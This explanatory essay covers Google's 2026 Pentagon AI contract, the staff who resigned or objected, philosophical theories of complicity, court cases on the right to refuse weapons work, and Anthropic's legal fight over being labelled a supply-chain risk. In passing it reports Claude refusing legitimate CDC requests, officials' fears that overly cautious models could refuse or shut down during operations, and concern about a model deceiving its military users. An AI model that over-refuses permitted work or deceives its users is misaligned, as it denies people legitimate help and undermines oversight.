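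René Mayrhofer, Google's director of Android platform security, signed the 2018 letter against Maven. In June, Mayrhofer (2026), in *Why I’m Forced to Say Farewell*, objected that the current US government had repeatedly broken international law under the label of "any lawful purpose". He described himself as a pacifist who would not work for militaries engaged in offensive war, though he judged defensive war differently, as eWeek's *Google Security Leader Resigns, Says Company Has ‘Lost Its Moral Compass’* reports. Mayrhofer, a professor in the EU, also left because he expected the military to use Google's AI "directly against me and mine", according to *A Google Director Quit Over the Company’s Pentagon AI Deal* (2026). He said he did not blame colleagues who stayed, since he had a tenured post and did not depend on Google's salary.

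Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at DeepMind, criticised the agreement under his own name without resigning first. He said he was "ashamed" of it, People Matters reports. He was still working at DeepMind in the summer, when he published an essay criticising the idea that Google could rely on trust in its leaders.

Sofia Liguori, an Italian research engineer in London, joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing electricity more efficiently. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she began to question her job when she learned about Project Nimbus, under which Google supplies AI and computing to Israel's military. She stopped working the day after the Pentagon deal became public, using up her sick leave and holiday, and resigned in October. Her objection was much broader than Turner's, because she had come to think that racing to deploy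 AI agents in present conditions would be "a net evil" even without military contracts. Turner's terms would therefore have met few of her objections, though they would have met many of his own.

Before she left Google, Liguori told Bloomberg that managers responded to concerns by encouraging staff to trust the leadership, but that "it's all left very broad" (quoted in International Business Times' *'Incredibly Ashamed'*). She revealed no secret wrongdoing, so this was public criticism rather than whistleblowing. British law protects workers who disclose certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger, but a moral objection to a contract that newspapers had already described would probably not qualify. She took more of a risk by speaking to Bloomberg while Google still employed her than by giving interviews about her resignation.

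Dean left Google in August with three colleagues to found a start-up, according to ITPro's *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis steps aside amid Google leadership shake-up*. No public evidence connects his departure with the contract. Nolan reports that at least one senior employee resigned from OpenAI over its Pentagon deal. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for the deal, which he called "sloppy and opportunistic".

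### Thompson's problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), writing about officials who shape government policies together. He objected to the common answer of holding the person at the top responsible for everything, because leaders often cannot know or control what their subordinates do, and can "take full responsibility" in public without losing anything. Blaming the whole organisation, or everyone in it equally, lets the people who did most of the harm hide among those who did very little.

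Thompson preferred to judge each person by what they contributed and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses them, so the fact that Google signed the contract does not settle who is responsible. Pichai led the company that signed it. The policy staff who never answered Turner may have contributed by failing to act, unless they had a good reason that he did not know about. An engineer who had not heard of the negotiations did nothing to bring about the contract, though she may contribute to what the military does under it.

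In a later article, *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), Thompson put more emphasis on the people who can change how an organisation works. If nobody can tell afterwards who was responsible for a disaster, somebody should have set up the organisation so that responsibility could be traced. Turner's terms try to do this by requiring a named person to judge each use of force, an official to answer for the whole system, and a record of how often Google's chief executive ignores a warning. An employee who cannot stop a contract may still be able to ask for such rules.

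### Kutz's account of joining in

Judging people by what each contributed is difficult when no single contribution makes a noticeable difference. Christopher Kutz, a philosopher of law, used the Allied firebombing of Dresden in February 1945 as his main example in *Complicity* (2000). Thousands of airmen took part, and the fire would have been about as terrible if any one of them had been absent. If people are responsible only for the difference they make, hardly any of the airmen were responsible for the destruction of Dresden.

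Kutz argued that we are accountable for what a group does when we intentionally take part in it, regardless of how much difference we make ourselves. An airman who means to do his part in a raid is accountable for the civilians it kills, even if he did not want them to die. But Kutz did not think that every participant deserves the same punishment. A minor participant might owe the victims an apology or some help in repairing the damage, while the raid's planners might owe much more.

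It can be hard to tell which project a Google engineer has joined. An engineer who improves Gemini's general reasoning intends to build a good model for everybody, while one who adjusts its filters for the Pentagon intends to make it work for the military. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether their work would continue if the military cancelled its order. The engineer adjusting the filters would have to stop, while the other would carry on with the same work. Kutz's theory therefore implicates the engineer adjusting the filters in military operations much more clearly.

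An engineer could exploit this by telling herself that she only corrects software errors. That narrow description should not excuse her under the theory, because her intention depends on the plan she is following, not on how she prefers to describe her work. A harder problem is that the theory does not account well for people who knowingly supply a wrongdoer without sharing his plan. A shopkeeper who sells a knife to a customer he knows is planning a murder has not joined in the murder, but he has certainly done something wrong.

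### Four factors and three Google employees

Chiara Lepora, a doctor who had worked in humanitarian aid, and the philosopher Robert Goodin deal with suppliers better in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). They treat complicity as a matter of degree. In simplified form, their formula for a person's blame is

K × (G × C + S)

K measures how freely a person acts and how much she knows, or ought to know, about her contribution and the wrong. G is the gravity of the wrong, C is the size of her contribution, and S is how far she shares the wrongdoer's purpose. Because S is added separately, she is to blame for sharing the purpose even if her contribution is tiny. If K is zero, she is not to blame at all.

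Suppose the military uses Gemini to select targets, with an officer approving each one in a few seconds, and wrongly kills civilians. The table compares an engineer who trains the general model, a safety researcher who trains it to refuse dangerous requests, and an engineer who relaxes those refusals for the Pentagon. All the numbers are invented, and G is 100 in every row.

| Employee | K | C | S | Blame |
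|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-training engineer | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0 | 1 |
| Safety researcher | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Contract engineer | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 | 18 |
| Contract engineer who also wants strikes with fewer checks | 0.9 | 0.2 | 20 | 36 |

The blame figures are meaningful only relative to one another. The contract engineer bears 18 times as much blame as the model-training engineer, mainly because she did more to make this use possible, but also because she knew who the customer was. The figures do not have to add up to a fixed total, so the engineers are no less to blame if a court convicts the officer who approved the strike.

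The safety researcher has the lowest figure, but this depends on what her work did. If officers trusted Gemini with targets only because she had made it follow instructions so reliably, her contribution might be 0.05 and her blame 3, more than that of the engineer who trained the model. A safety researcher therefore has to ask which uses her work makes possible, rather than assume that safety work is harmless.

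The formula also helps assess Mayrhofer's resignation. He made phones more secure, so his contribution to anything the military does with Gemini was close to zero, and he could probably have stayed without being complicit in it. His decision makes more sense as a refusal to belong to a company that was arming a government he feared. That is a good reason for him to leave, but a much weaker one for an Android engineer who feels differently.

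### When the supplier cannot see

Gemini's military users will work on networks disconnected from the internet, so Google cannot see what they ask or what they do with the answers. The company has stressed that it provides only API access, which normally means a customer sends requests to the supplier's computers. Turner suspects that Google instead installs servers inside the military's network. If he is right, the term "API access" implies more supervision than Google has.

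A supplier may never find out that it contributed to a wrong. An American cruise missile strike on a girls' school in Iran killed 168 children and staff, according to Common Dreams. Turner wrote that Anthropic's chief executive still did not know whether his company's model had played any part in the strike.

Ignorance usually reduces blame, but less so when people could have avoided it. Lepora and Goodin count what a person should have known when they assess blame, and criminal courts often treat someone who deliberately avoids learning a fact as if they knew it. Google's leaders agreed to a contract under which they would not know how the military used their model, so they can hardly offer that ignorance as an excuse later. The engineers have a better excuse because they did not choose the terms.

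Google knows a good deal about what the Pentagon wants, even if it knows nothing about a given day's operations. The Pentagon has asked for $54.6 billion for a group that develops autonomous warfare, according to The Next Web. Google's leaders could answer that no supplier watches its customers all day, and that few people call a steel company complicit in bombing when it does not know which of its beams go into a bomb factory. But Google, unlike a steel company, adjusts its product at the military's request so that it refuses less often.

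An employee will probably never see how the military used the model, so waiting for evidence of misuse in effect means deciding to stay. She has to judge the contract as a whole, including the worst uses it allows and how likely they are.

Google could improve on this without reading military secrets. Turner proposed that both sides agree on a neutral auditor to check how the military uses the model. An auditor with a security clearance could limit the report to whether the military had kept to the terms. An engineer can insist on such an audit and still accept that elected governments should make the decisions, because she is asking for much less than a veto over military operations.

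### Whether a seat at the table is worth keeping

Hassabis has given the best-known defence of staying at Google. When DeepMind joined the company, he wanted legal structures that would keep its technology safe without relying on trust, but he did not get them. He told his biographer that he then put his energy "into creating real trust", so that he could help decide safety questions when they came up.

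People who stay can point to some results. The employees who stopped Maven in 2018 mostly stayed at Google, and so did the reviewers who looked at the drone contest. Resignations can also remove the people most likely to object, as when Parnas left the SDI panel. Lepora and Goodin's theory also allows for staying, since they think complicity can sometimes be the right choice overall. They discuss the aid agencies that fed Rwandan refugees in 1994, in camps controlled by men who had just carried out a genocide and took some of the supplies. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières left, while other sections stayed longer to treat the sick. The agencies that stayed helped murderers to some extent but also saved people who would otherwise have died.

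Turner replies by asking what Hassabis's presence achieved. The classified contract was as clear a test of their influence as Google's staff are likely to get, and they won no binding terms in it. Hassabis had also co-written the post that dropped the old prohibitions. Turner concedes that Hassabis's presence may have prevented something worse, but finds the terms close to the worst he could imagine.

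Turner's evidence about Dean is weaker. He infers that Dean never threatened to resign, because otherwise the contract would contain at least one binding limit. How good this inference is depends on how much a threat could have achieved. Suppose that one starts with an even chance that Dean made a threat, and that only a threat could have won a binding term. If a threat would have worked nine times in ten, the lack of any such term reduces the chance that he made one to about 9%. If it would have worked only three times in ten, because the Pentagon was insisting on all-lawful-use clauses from every supplier, the chance is still about 41%. (These numbers are invented too.)

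But Turner does not need the inference. If a threat from Dean, Google's chief scientist, would probably have worked, then nobody with that much influence seems to have used it. If it would probably have failed, taking part in the company's discussions gives a person little influence over the decisions that matter most. Either way, a junior engineer should not count on having more influence over the next contract than Dean had over this one.

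An employee who stays can still influence smaller decisions, and for some jobs that is reason enough to stay. Turner worries that nobody on a sealed military network will be trained to read the model's written reasoning for signs that it is deceiving its users. If so, a safety researcher who could teach military staff to do this might prevent a serious accident, and would have a better reason to stay than the engineer who relaxes the filters. If after a year she cannot name anything she has changed, she is probably staying for some other reason.

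Trusting a particular person also has the drawback that the person may change jobs. In August Hassabis became Alphabet's chief scientist, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the daily running of DeepMind, as Fortune's *Sudden shakeup at Google DeepMind* (2026) reported. Employees who had stayed because they trusted Hassabis's judgement now had to trust somebody else's. A binding contract term or a review panel would not have depended on who held the job.

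### What the 2018 pledge requires

In 2018 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on dangers from technology, organised a public pledge against lethal autonomous weapons. Signers promised that they would "neither participate in nor support" developing, making, trading or using them. DeepMind signed as an organisation, and Hassabis, Dean and DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg signed individually.

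A signer who is still at Google can argue that she has kept this promise because she works on a general-purpose model, she knows of no autonomous weapon that uses it, and the contract discourages such use. She can also argue that someone who builds maps or chips for many customers does not "support" everything those customers do. This reading of "support" is plausible for a signer who trains the general model, but less so for one who works on the contract.

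Turner reads "support" more broadly, so that a company supports autonomous weapons if it supplies its best AI to a military that wants to build them while giving up the right to object. He seems right about DeepMind as an organisation. Anyone who read the pledge in 2018 would have taken it to rule out a deal like this one, and a public promise should mean what the public could reasonably take it to mean. DeepMind's leaders were therefore obliged at least to insist on a binding exclusion of autonomous weapons, and to oppose the deal if they could not get one.

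Individual signers without that kind of power have weaker obligations under the pledge. It plainly forbids them to work on autonomous weapons, and it gives them a strong reason to object to the contract and refuse tasks under it. Whether it also requires them to resign depends on how much their ordinary work helps the military, and most of them do not help it much. Losing a career can sometimes excuse someone who never made a promise, but it does not excuse the signers, because they chose to be bound and the most senior of them could afford to leave.

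A signer might also have changed her mind since 2018 and decided that the war in Ukraine, or China's progress, makes autonomous weapons necessary. No single person can release her from a promise to the public, but if she now thinks that keeping it would put many lives at risk, she may be justified in breaking it. She ought to say openly that she is breaking it, because other people may still be relying on her word. Pressure from a government or a customer is a much worse reason to break the pledge, since the pledge was supposed to withstand such pressure.

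Turner thinks signers have three honest options: explain how staying is consistent with the pledge, explain why they no longer hold it, or quit. This is a modest demand, since even a signer whom confidentiality prevents from discussing the contract can say whether she still stands by her pledge. Turner adds that if signers say nothing, governments and companies will learn to ignore future pledges, including those about dangers unrelated to weapons.

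After Dean left, Turner credited him with honouring the pledge. Dean did stop contributing to Google's models when he left, but he has not publicly linked his departure to the pledge, so the signers still at Google cannot tell whether he thought it required him to leave.

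## Court cases on the right to refuse weapons and AI work

The employees who left Google over its Pentagon contract did so legally. Someone who wants to stay but refuse a single task has much weaker protection. Most court cases about such refusals come from foundries, drug companies and the army rather than AI laboratories. In 2026 two American courts also disagreed about what the government may do to an AI company that refuses.

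### Leaving, refusing a task and being forced to work

People who claim a "right to refuse" may mean that they can quit, that they can keep their job while turning down part of it, or that the state cannot make them do the work. American law treats these claims very differently.

An engineer in California can quit whenever she likes. The Thirteenth Amendment forbids involuntary servitude, and in *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911) the Supreme Court held that a state cannot get around that ban by making it a crime to quit a job. The Court struck down a law that presumed a worker guilty of fraud if he took an advance on his wages and then left. The engineer's employer may be able to reclaim a signing bonus or enforce a confidentiality agreement, but no court will order her to keep working.

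A scientist or engineer will find it harder to refuse a task and keep her job. Most Americans work "at will", which means either side may end the job at any time and for almost any reason. A company can therefore fire her for turning down military work unless an exception applies.

The US government has rarely tried to direct civilian labour, even in wartime. President Roosevelt asked Congress in 1944 for a law that would send civilians into war work, but Congress never passed one. The main exception is the military draft, which the Supreme Court ruled in 1918 is not involuntary servitude.

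### The foundry worker who would not make tank turrets

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Thomas v. Review Board* (1981) concerned Eddie Thomas, a Jehovah's Witness who made sheet steel for industry at an Indiana foundry. The company closed his department and moved him to one that made tank turrets. All the remaining departments made weapons, so he asked to be laid off. The company refused, and he quit. Indiana then denied him unemployment benefits because he had left for personal reasons.

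The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Thomas by eight votes to one. The Court reasoned that when a state makes people choose between their faith and a public benefit, it puts heavy pressure on them to abandon their faith, and it needs a compelling reason for imposing that choice. Indiana said it wanted to prevent mass resignations and discourage employers from questioning applicants about religion, but it had no evidence that either problem would arise.

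Thomas admitted that he could in good conscience make steel that others might use to build a tank. A fellow Jehovah's Witness at the plant saw nothing wrong with making tank turrets. Indiana's highest court had counted both facts against him, but the U.S. Supreme Court said that judges should not decide whether the line a believer draws is reasonable. An engineer who will train a general model but won't tune it for targeting draws much the same line as Thomas, and she may find it as hard to explain as he did.

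But Thomas won only unemployment benefits, not his old job or a different one. The ruling also protects only religious beliefs. Indiana's judges had called his objection a "personal philosophical choice", and he would have lost if that had been true. Justice William Rehnquist dissented, arguing that a state need not adapt a general law to anyone's religious conscience. The court largely adopted his view in *Employment Division v. Smith* (1990), though it left the rule on unemployment benefits in place.

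A religious employee who wants to keep her job has a better argument under the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which requires employers to accommodate religious practice unless doing so causes undue hardship. In *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023), about a postal worker who would not deliver parcels on Sundays, the Supreme Court said that undue hardship means a substantial cost to the business. A company with thousands of engineers would struggle to show that moving one to another team costs that much.

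The federal agency that enforces the act also counts moral convictions as religious if a person holds them as strongly as others hold a traditional faith, but it does not count political opinions. A lifelong pacifist might therefore qualify without believing in God, but an engineer who would work for the military under a different president probably would not qualify.

### The doctor who objected to saccharin

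Grace Pierce was a research director at a drug company in New Jersey and the only medical doctor on a team developing a liquid medicine for diarrhoea in children and elderly people. The formula contained saccharin, which some researchers then suspected of causing cancer. The team at first agreed that it was unsuitable for the United States, and developing a version with less saccharin might have taken about three months. But after the marketing division intervened, everyone except Pierce decided to go ahead with the original formula. She told her supervisor that the Hippocratic oath forbade her to continue. He took her off the project, and she resigned because she believed the company was demoting her.

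In *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp* (1980), the Supreme Court of New Jersey assumed in Pierce's favour that Ortho had forced her out over the drug. It then created an exception to the at-will rule that bars employers from firing someone for refusing to do something that would violate "a clear mandate of public policy". Such a mandate can come from statutes, regulations or earlier judgments, and in some cases from a professional code of ethics, but not from an employee's own morals.

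Pierce still lost. The judges found the oath's promise to do no harm too general to forbid laboratory research, and the company could not have tested the drug on anyone without federal approval. Pierce had also called saccharin controversial rather than harmful. The majority warned that "chaos would result" if one doctor could decide, as a matter of conscience, whether a project continued.

That is a good argument against giving each researcher a veto, but Pierce did not need one to keep her job. By the time she resigned, her supervisor had reassigned her and the project was going on without her. Justice Morris Pashman argued in his dissent that a jury should have heard her case. He cited four sets of rules on medical experiments, including the Nuremberg Code, which American judges wrote after trying Nazi doctors. The majority replied that Pierce had not relied on any of them.

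One of the court's examples is an engineer who will lose his job unless he falsifies data or approves a product that does not meet its specifications. The manager who hid a failed test wanted his engineer to do much the same, so she would have a strong claim under the judgment if he fired her for refusing.

An engineer who refuses lawful targeting work has a much weaker claim. An all-lawful-use clause covers only lawful uses, and Congress has not prohibited autonomous weapons, so she would have trouble finding a public policy that the work violates. *Pierce* also binds only New Jersey courts. The judges in *Pierce* cited a California case about an employee fired for refusing to help fix prices illegally. California's courts have since required that the policy come from a constitution, statute or regulation, so a professional code alone would not support her claim there.

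New Jersey's legislature later protected employees who refuse to take part in practices they reasonably believe are incompatible with public policy on health, safety or the environment, according to FindLaw's account of a later case. But the legal advice service LSNJLAW says a breach of personal or moral beliefs is still not enough by itself, and warns that claims like Pierce's are difficult to win.

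### The German researchers and the drug for radiation sickness

The German Federal Labour Court took a different approach in its judgment of 24 May 1989 (2 AZR 285/88). Doctors in a drug company's research department had refused to work on an anti-nausea substance. It could help cancer patients, but a company document also mentioned a possible market in a nuclear war, because soldiers exposed to radiation could fight for longer if they were not vomiting. The doctors thought such a drug would make nuclear war easier to contemplate. The company dismissed them.

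Germany's constitution protects freedom of conscience as well as religion, and its civil code requires employers to be fair when they decide what work to assign. The court put the two rules together and held that an employer must take an employee's serious moral conflict into account. Judges may ask whether the conflict is genuine, but not whether the employee's moral view is correct. They then weigh it against the employer's interests by asking

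- whether the employee should have expected such work when signing the contract,
- whether the employer urgently needs this particular person to do it, and
- whether the same conflict is likely to come up again and again.

If the employer had no right to assign the work, the employee does not break the contract by refusing it. But the employer may still dismiss the employee if it has no other suitable work for them. The lower court had accepted the doctors' dismissals, but the Federal Labour Court sent the case back. In 2011 it confirmed the general approach in the case of a Muslim shop worker who refused to stack bottles of alcohol.

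Under this rule, an engineer has a better claim if her employer has changed what it does. Someone who joined Google in Munich while its principles excluded weapons could say she had no reason to expect military work, but a colleague hired after the classified contract became public could hardly say so. A large company could also usually offer either of them other work.

The German court recognised that a useful drug could have a military purpose that some of its makers could not accept. That case fits AI better than Thomas's does, because a tank turret is plainly part of a weapon. But the rule would also be a greater burden on AI employers. If every improvement to a general model may help the military, an engineer with a broad enough objection could refuse nearly all her work, and her company would have no other work to give her.

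### UNESCO's recommendation and the professional codes

The closest thing to an international right to refuse is in the *Recommendation on Science and Scientific Researchers*, which UNESCO's member states adopted in November 2017. Under it, researchers should have the right to withdraw "if their conscience so dictates" from projects that undermine human welfare, dignity or human rights, or that are "dual use", meaning that they have both civilian and military applications. Researchers should also have the right and the responsibility to report their concerns about such projects. The 1974 version mentioned withdrawal only as a last resort.

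The right to withdraw in the UNESCO recommendation would cover the Californian engineer, the German doctors and probably Grace Pierce. But the recommendation does not bind governments, and an employee cannot sue her employer for ignoring it. It also does not say whether a researcher who withdraws should keep her job. The United States announced in July 2025 that it would leave UNESCO at the end of 2026. The recommendation is therefore most useful as a model for contracts. A laboratory that wanted to attract cautious researchers could write the same right into its employment contracts, and a court could then enforce it.

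The main American codes for engineers do not rule out weapons work. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers and the National Society of Professional Engineers both tell their members to hold public safety, health and welfare "paramount". The Association for Computing Machinery tells its members to avoid harm and report risks. It also allows a member to break an unethical rule if she takes responsibility for the consequences. An employer's lawyer would argue that "paramount" is no more specific than the Hippocratic oath in Pierce's case.

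### Objecting to one war

A government that drafts people also decides which objections of conscience exempt them. In *Gillette v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court heard the cases of two men who objected to the war in Vietnam but not to all war. Guy Gillette had refused to report for service, though he said he would fight to defend the United States. Louis Negre, a Catholic already in the army, based his objection on his church's teaching that only some wars are just.

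The law exempted only people with a conscientious objection to "participation in war in any form". By eight votes to one, the court held that this excluded both men and that the Constitution did not require Congress to exempt them. Justice Thurgood Marshall accepted that people who objected to only one war could be sincere, but reasoned that such an objection depends on facts that change and is hard to separate from ordinary political disagreement. He worried that draft boards would excuse whoever argued best.

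That worry is reasonable, yet it is odd that the rule excuses a man who has rejected all war since childhood but not one who has studied a particular war and concluded that it is unjust. Negre's church asked him to distinguish just wars from unjust ones.

Most people who object to military AI are selective in the same way. Alex Turner's proposed contract for Google exempted missile defence, and René Mayrhofer judged defensive war differently from offensive war. Neither could have met the test that Gillette failed. *Gillette* does not apply to civilians who turn down a contract or leave a job, and the United States has drafted nobody since 1973. The ruling would matter if Congress drafted people with technical skills, as it could under a standby plan that already exists for medical staff. It matters sooner for people who join the military voluntarily. In June 2025 four technology executives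 became lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve, and an officer on duty cannot refuse a lawful order because she opposes the war.

### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the clearest test so far of what happens to a company that refuses military demands. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used the company's Claude models since 2024, under terms that allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. The company agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

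Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told officials that Claude was not yet reliable enough to fight without human control. He also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The limits on military use were only contractual promises. Once the military had a model on its own systems, Anthropic could not see how it was used or enforce those limits.

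On 24 February 2026 Secretary Hegseth met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Two days after the meeting, Amodei replied publicly that the company could not "in good conscience" agree.

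### What the Defense Production Act can require

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War. It lets the president require a company to accept orders that he considers necessary for national defence and to fill them before other orders. He can also allocate materials, services and facilities. Anyone who wilfully disobeys can be fined up to $10,000 and imprisoned for up to a year. In 2023 President Biden used the act to make AI developers report their safety tests to the government.

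Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no court has decided whether it would have let him remove Anthropic's limits. The government could have argued that it wanted the same software Anthropic already sold, since the limits were only written terms. Anthropic could have cited Commerce Department rules, which normally let a supplier reject an order if the customer wants something the supplier does not make or will not meet its regular terms of sale. But the department can direct a company to accept the order anyway, and "regular terms of sale" may cover only matters like price and payment.

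The government would have a weaker case if it demanded a model retrained to refuse less. That would be a new product, and the act is much better suited to giving a customer's orders priority than to dictating what a company develops.

Engineers have more protection under the act than their employer does, because the power to impose orders excludes "contracts of employment". The president could make Anthropic accept an order, but he could not use that power to make a particular engineer work on it. She could resign, and the company would have to fill the order with its remaining staff. The company could also fire her for refusing the task, and the legal order would give it a better excuse than usual.

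### The two designations and the government's reasons

On 27 February, before the deadline had passed, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Within days he formally declared the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. Challenges under the newer law, from 2018, go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*), so Anthropic sued both there and in California on 9 March.

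Emil Michael, who had negotiated for the Pentagon, gave its reasons in a four-page memorandum. He argued that a supplier that insists on limits beyond the law is claiming a say in military operations. According to Michael, Anthropic had told officials in December that they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. He also complained that the company had used the press to pressure the Pentagon, and that one of its executives had questioned a use of Claude during an operation. Amodei had since confirmed that the company did not object to that use. Michael concluded that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during a war.

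Officials had some reason to worry about depending on a supplier like this. Commanders would not want to have to call a company during a battle. A model trained to be cautious can also refuse requests when nobody intends it to, which could get soldiers killed in combat. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped fix the problem.

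Thayer (2026) gives the most reasonable version of the government's case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but should not supply a system the military depends on while keeping control over its lawful uses. The Pentagon could act on this argument by buying elsewhere, which Amodei had offered to help it do. The harder question for the courts was whether the argument justified any action beyond switching suppliers.

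### The California ruling of August 2026

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond first. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael's memorandum listed the company's statements to the press among the reasons for the designation.

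Lin also held that Anthropic did not fit the law Hegseth had used in the case before her, which concerns the danger that "an adversary" will sabotage a military system. A company that argues openly about a contract is not behaving like a saboteur. The government did not dispute Anthropic's evidence that it could not alter or switch off a model after delivery and that the Pentagon tested each new model before using it. The government's lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version, but they accepted that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other company's, so their remaining argument was that they did not trust Anthropic.

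She thought the government's conduct made that hard to believe. Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law meant for essential suppliers, only days before he called the company a threat. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. The email is strong evidence, because an official who feared sabotage would be unlikely to seek a new contract. Hegseth's threat to use the Act is weaker evidence, because badly needing a product can itself make a government fear a supplier who might withhold it.

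Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California stressed that the Pentagon could choose any supplier and did not order it to buy Claude, but she struck down the wider punishments of Anthropic. By then the government had conceded that Hegseth had no legal power to forbid military contractors to deal with Anthropic. Its lawyers had also said that contractors could use Claude for other customers, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

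### The appeals ruling of September 2026

The judges in Washington had been more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. In April they refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes them weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military supplies during an armed conflict.

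On 25 September the appeals court ruled two to one for the government, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that Hegseth had raised the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained AI models shutting down and causing military operations to fail, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. The majority found "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk and rejected the claim of retaliation.

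| | California, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A military procurement law | The 2018 supply-chain security law |
| Whose sabotage or interference the law covers | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Was there a real security risk? | No good reason to expect sabotage | Ample support for the Pentagon's view |
| Did the government retaliate for speech? | Yes | No |
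| Practical result | Strikes down the government-wide ban and the boycott by contractors | Keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain |

The wording of the two laws explains part of the disagreement, because the 2018 law does not require the supplier to be hostile. The wording cannot explain why only one court saw retaliation, since both were judging the same officials' actions over the same few weeks. Katsas and Rao were much more willing to defer to the Pentagon on security.

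At the hearing in May, Rao called Claude a "fundamental black box" and Katsas worried that it was unpredictable, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both descriptions fit every large language model that the Pentagon buys. If unpredictability is enough to justify exclusion, Hegseth could exclude any AI supplier, and in practice he would exclude those that argue with him. Katsas could answer that Anthropic added to the ordinary uncertainty by insisting on limits. The limits did make the contract less certain, but Anthropic had no way to enforce them once the model was on a military network.

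### The researchers who supported a competitor

Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies filed a brief supporting Anthropic in California, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs in Washington in a personal capacity. Their employers stood to gain if Anthropic lost its government customers. The 38 argued that punishing the company would "chill open deliberation" among the people best placed to see how AI could go catastrophically wrong. They did not ask the court to approve Anthropic's limits. Judge Lin cited their brief when she found that the punishment would deter others from speaking, which the government had not contested.

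The First Amendment restrains the government, so Anthropic's victory in California does not stop a private company from firing an engineer who criticises a contract. California law forbids employers from controlling their employees' political activities, which may protect someone who signs a court brief but probably not someone who refuses a task. Researchers employed directly by the government can invoke the First Amendment, but judges weigh their right to speak on public matters against the government's interest in running an efficient workplace.

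### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington appeals court to reconsider. It argued that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without signs of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to hear the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. In mid-November the case was still open.

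If the ruling stands, a company that rejects the Pentagon's terms risks losing a contract and being excluded from the Pentagon's whole supply chain. The engineer in California can still resign, but her best chance of keeping her work out of weapons without resigning was to persuade her employer to insist on limits. The ruling gives her employer a strong reason to refuse.
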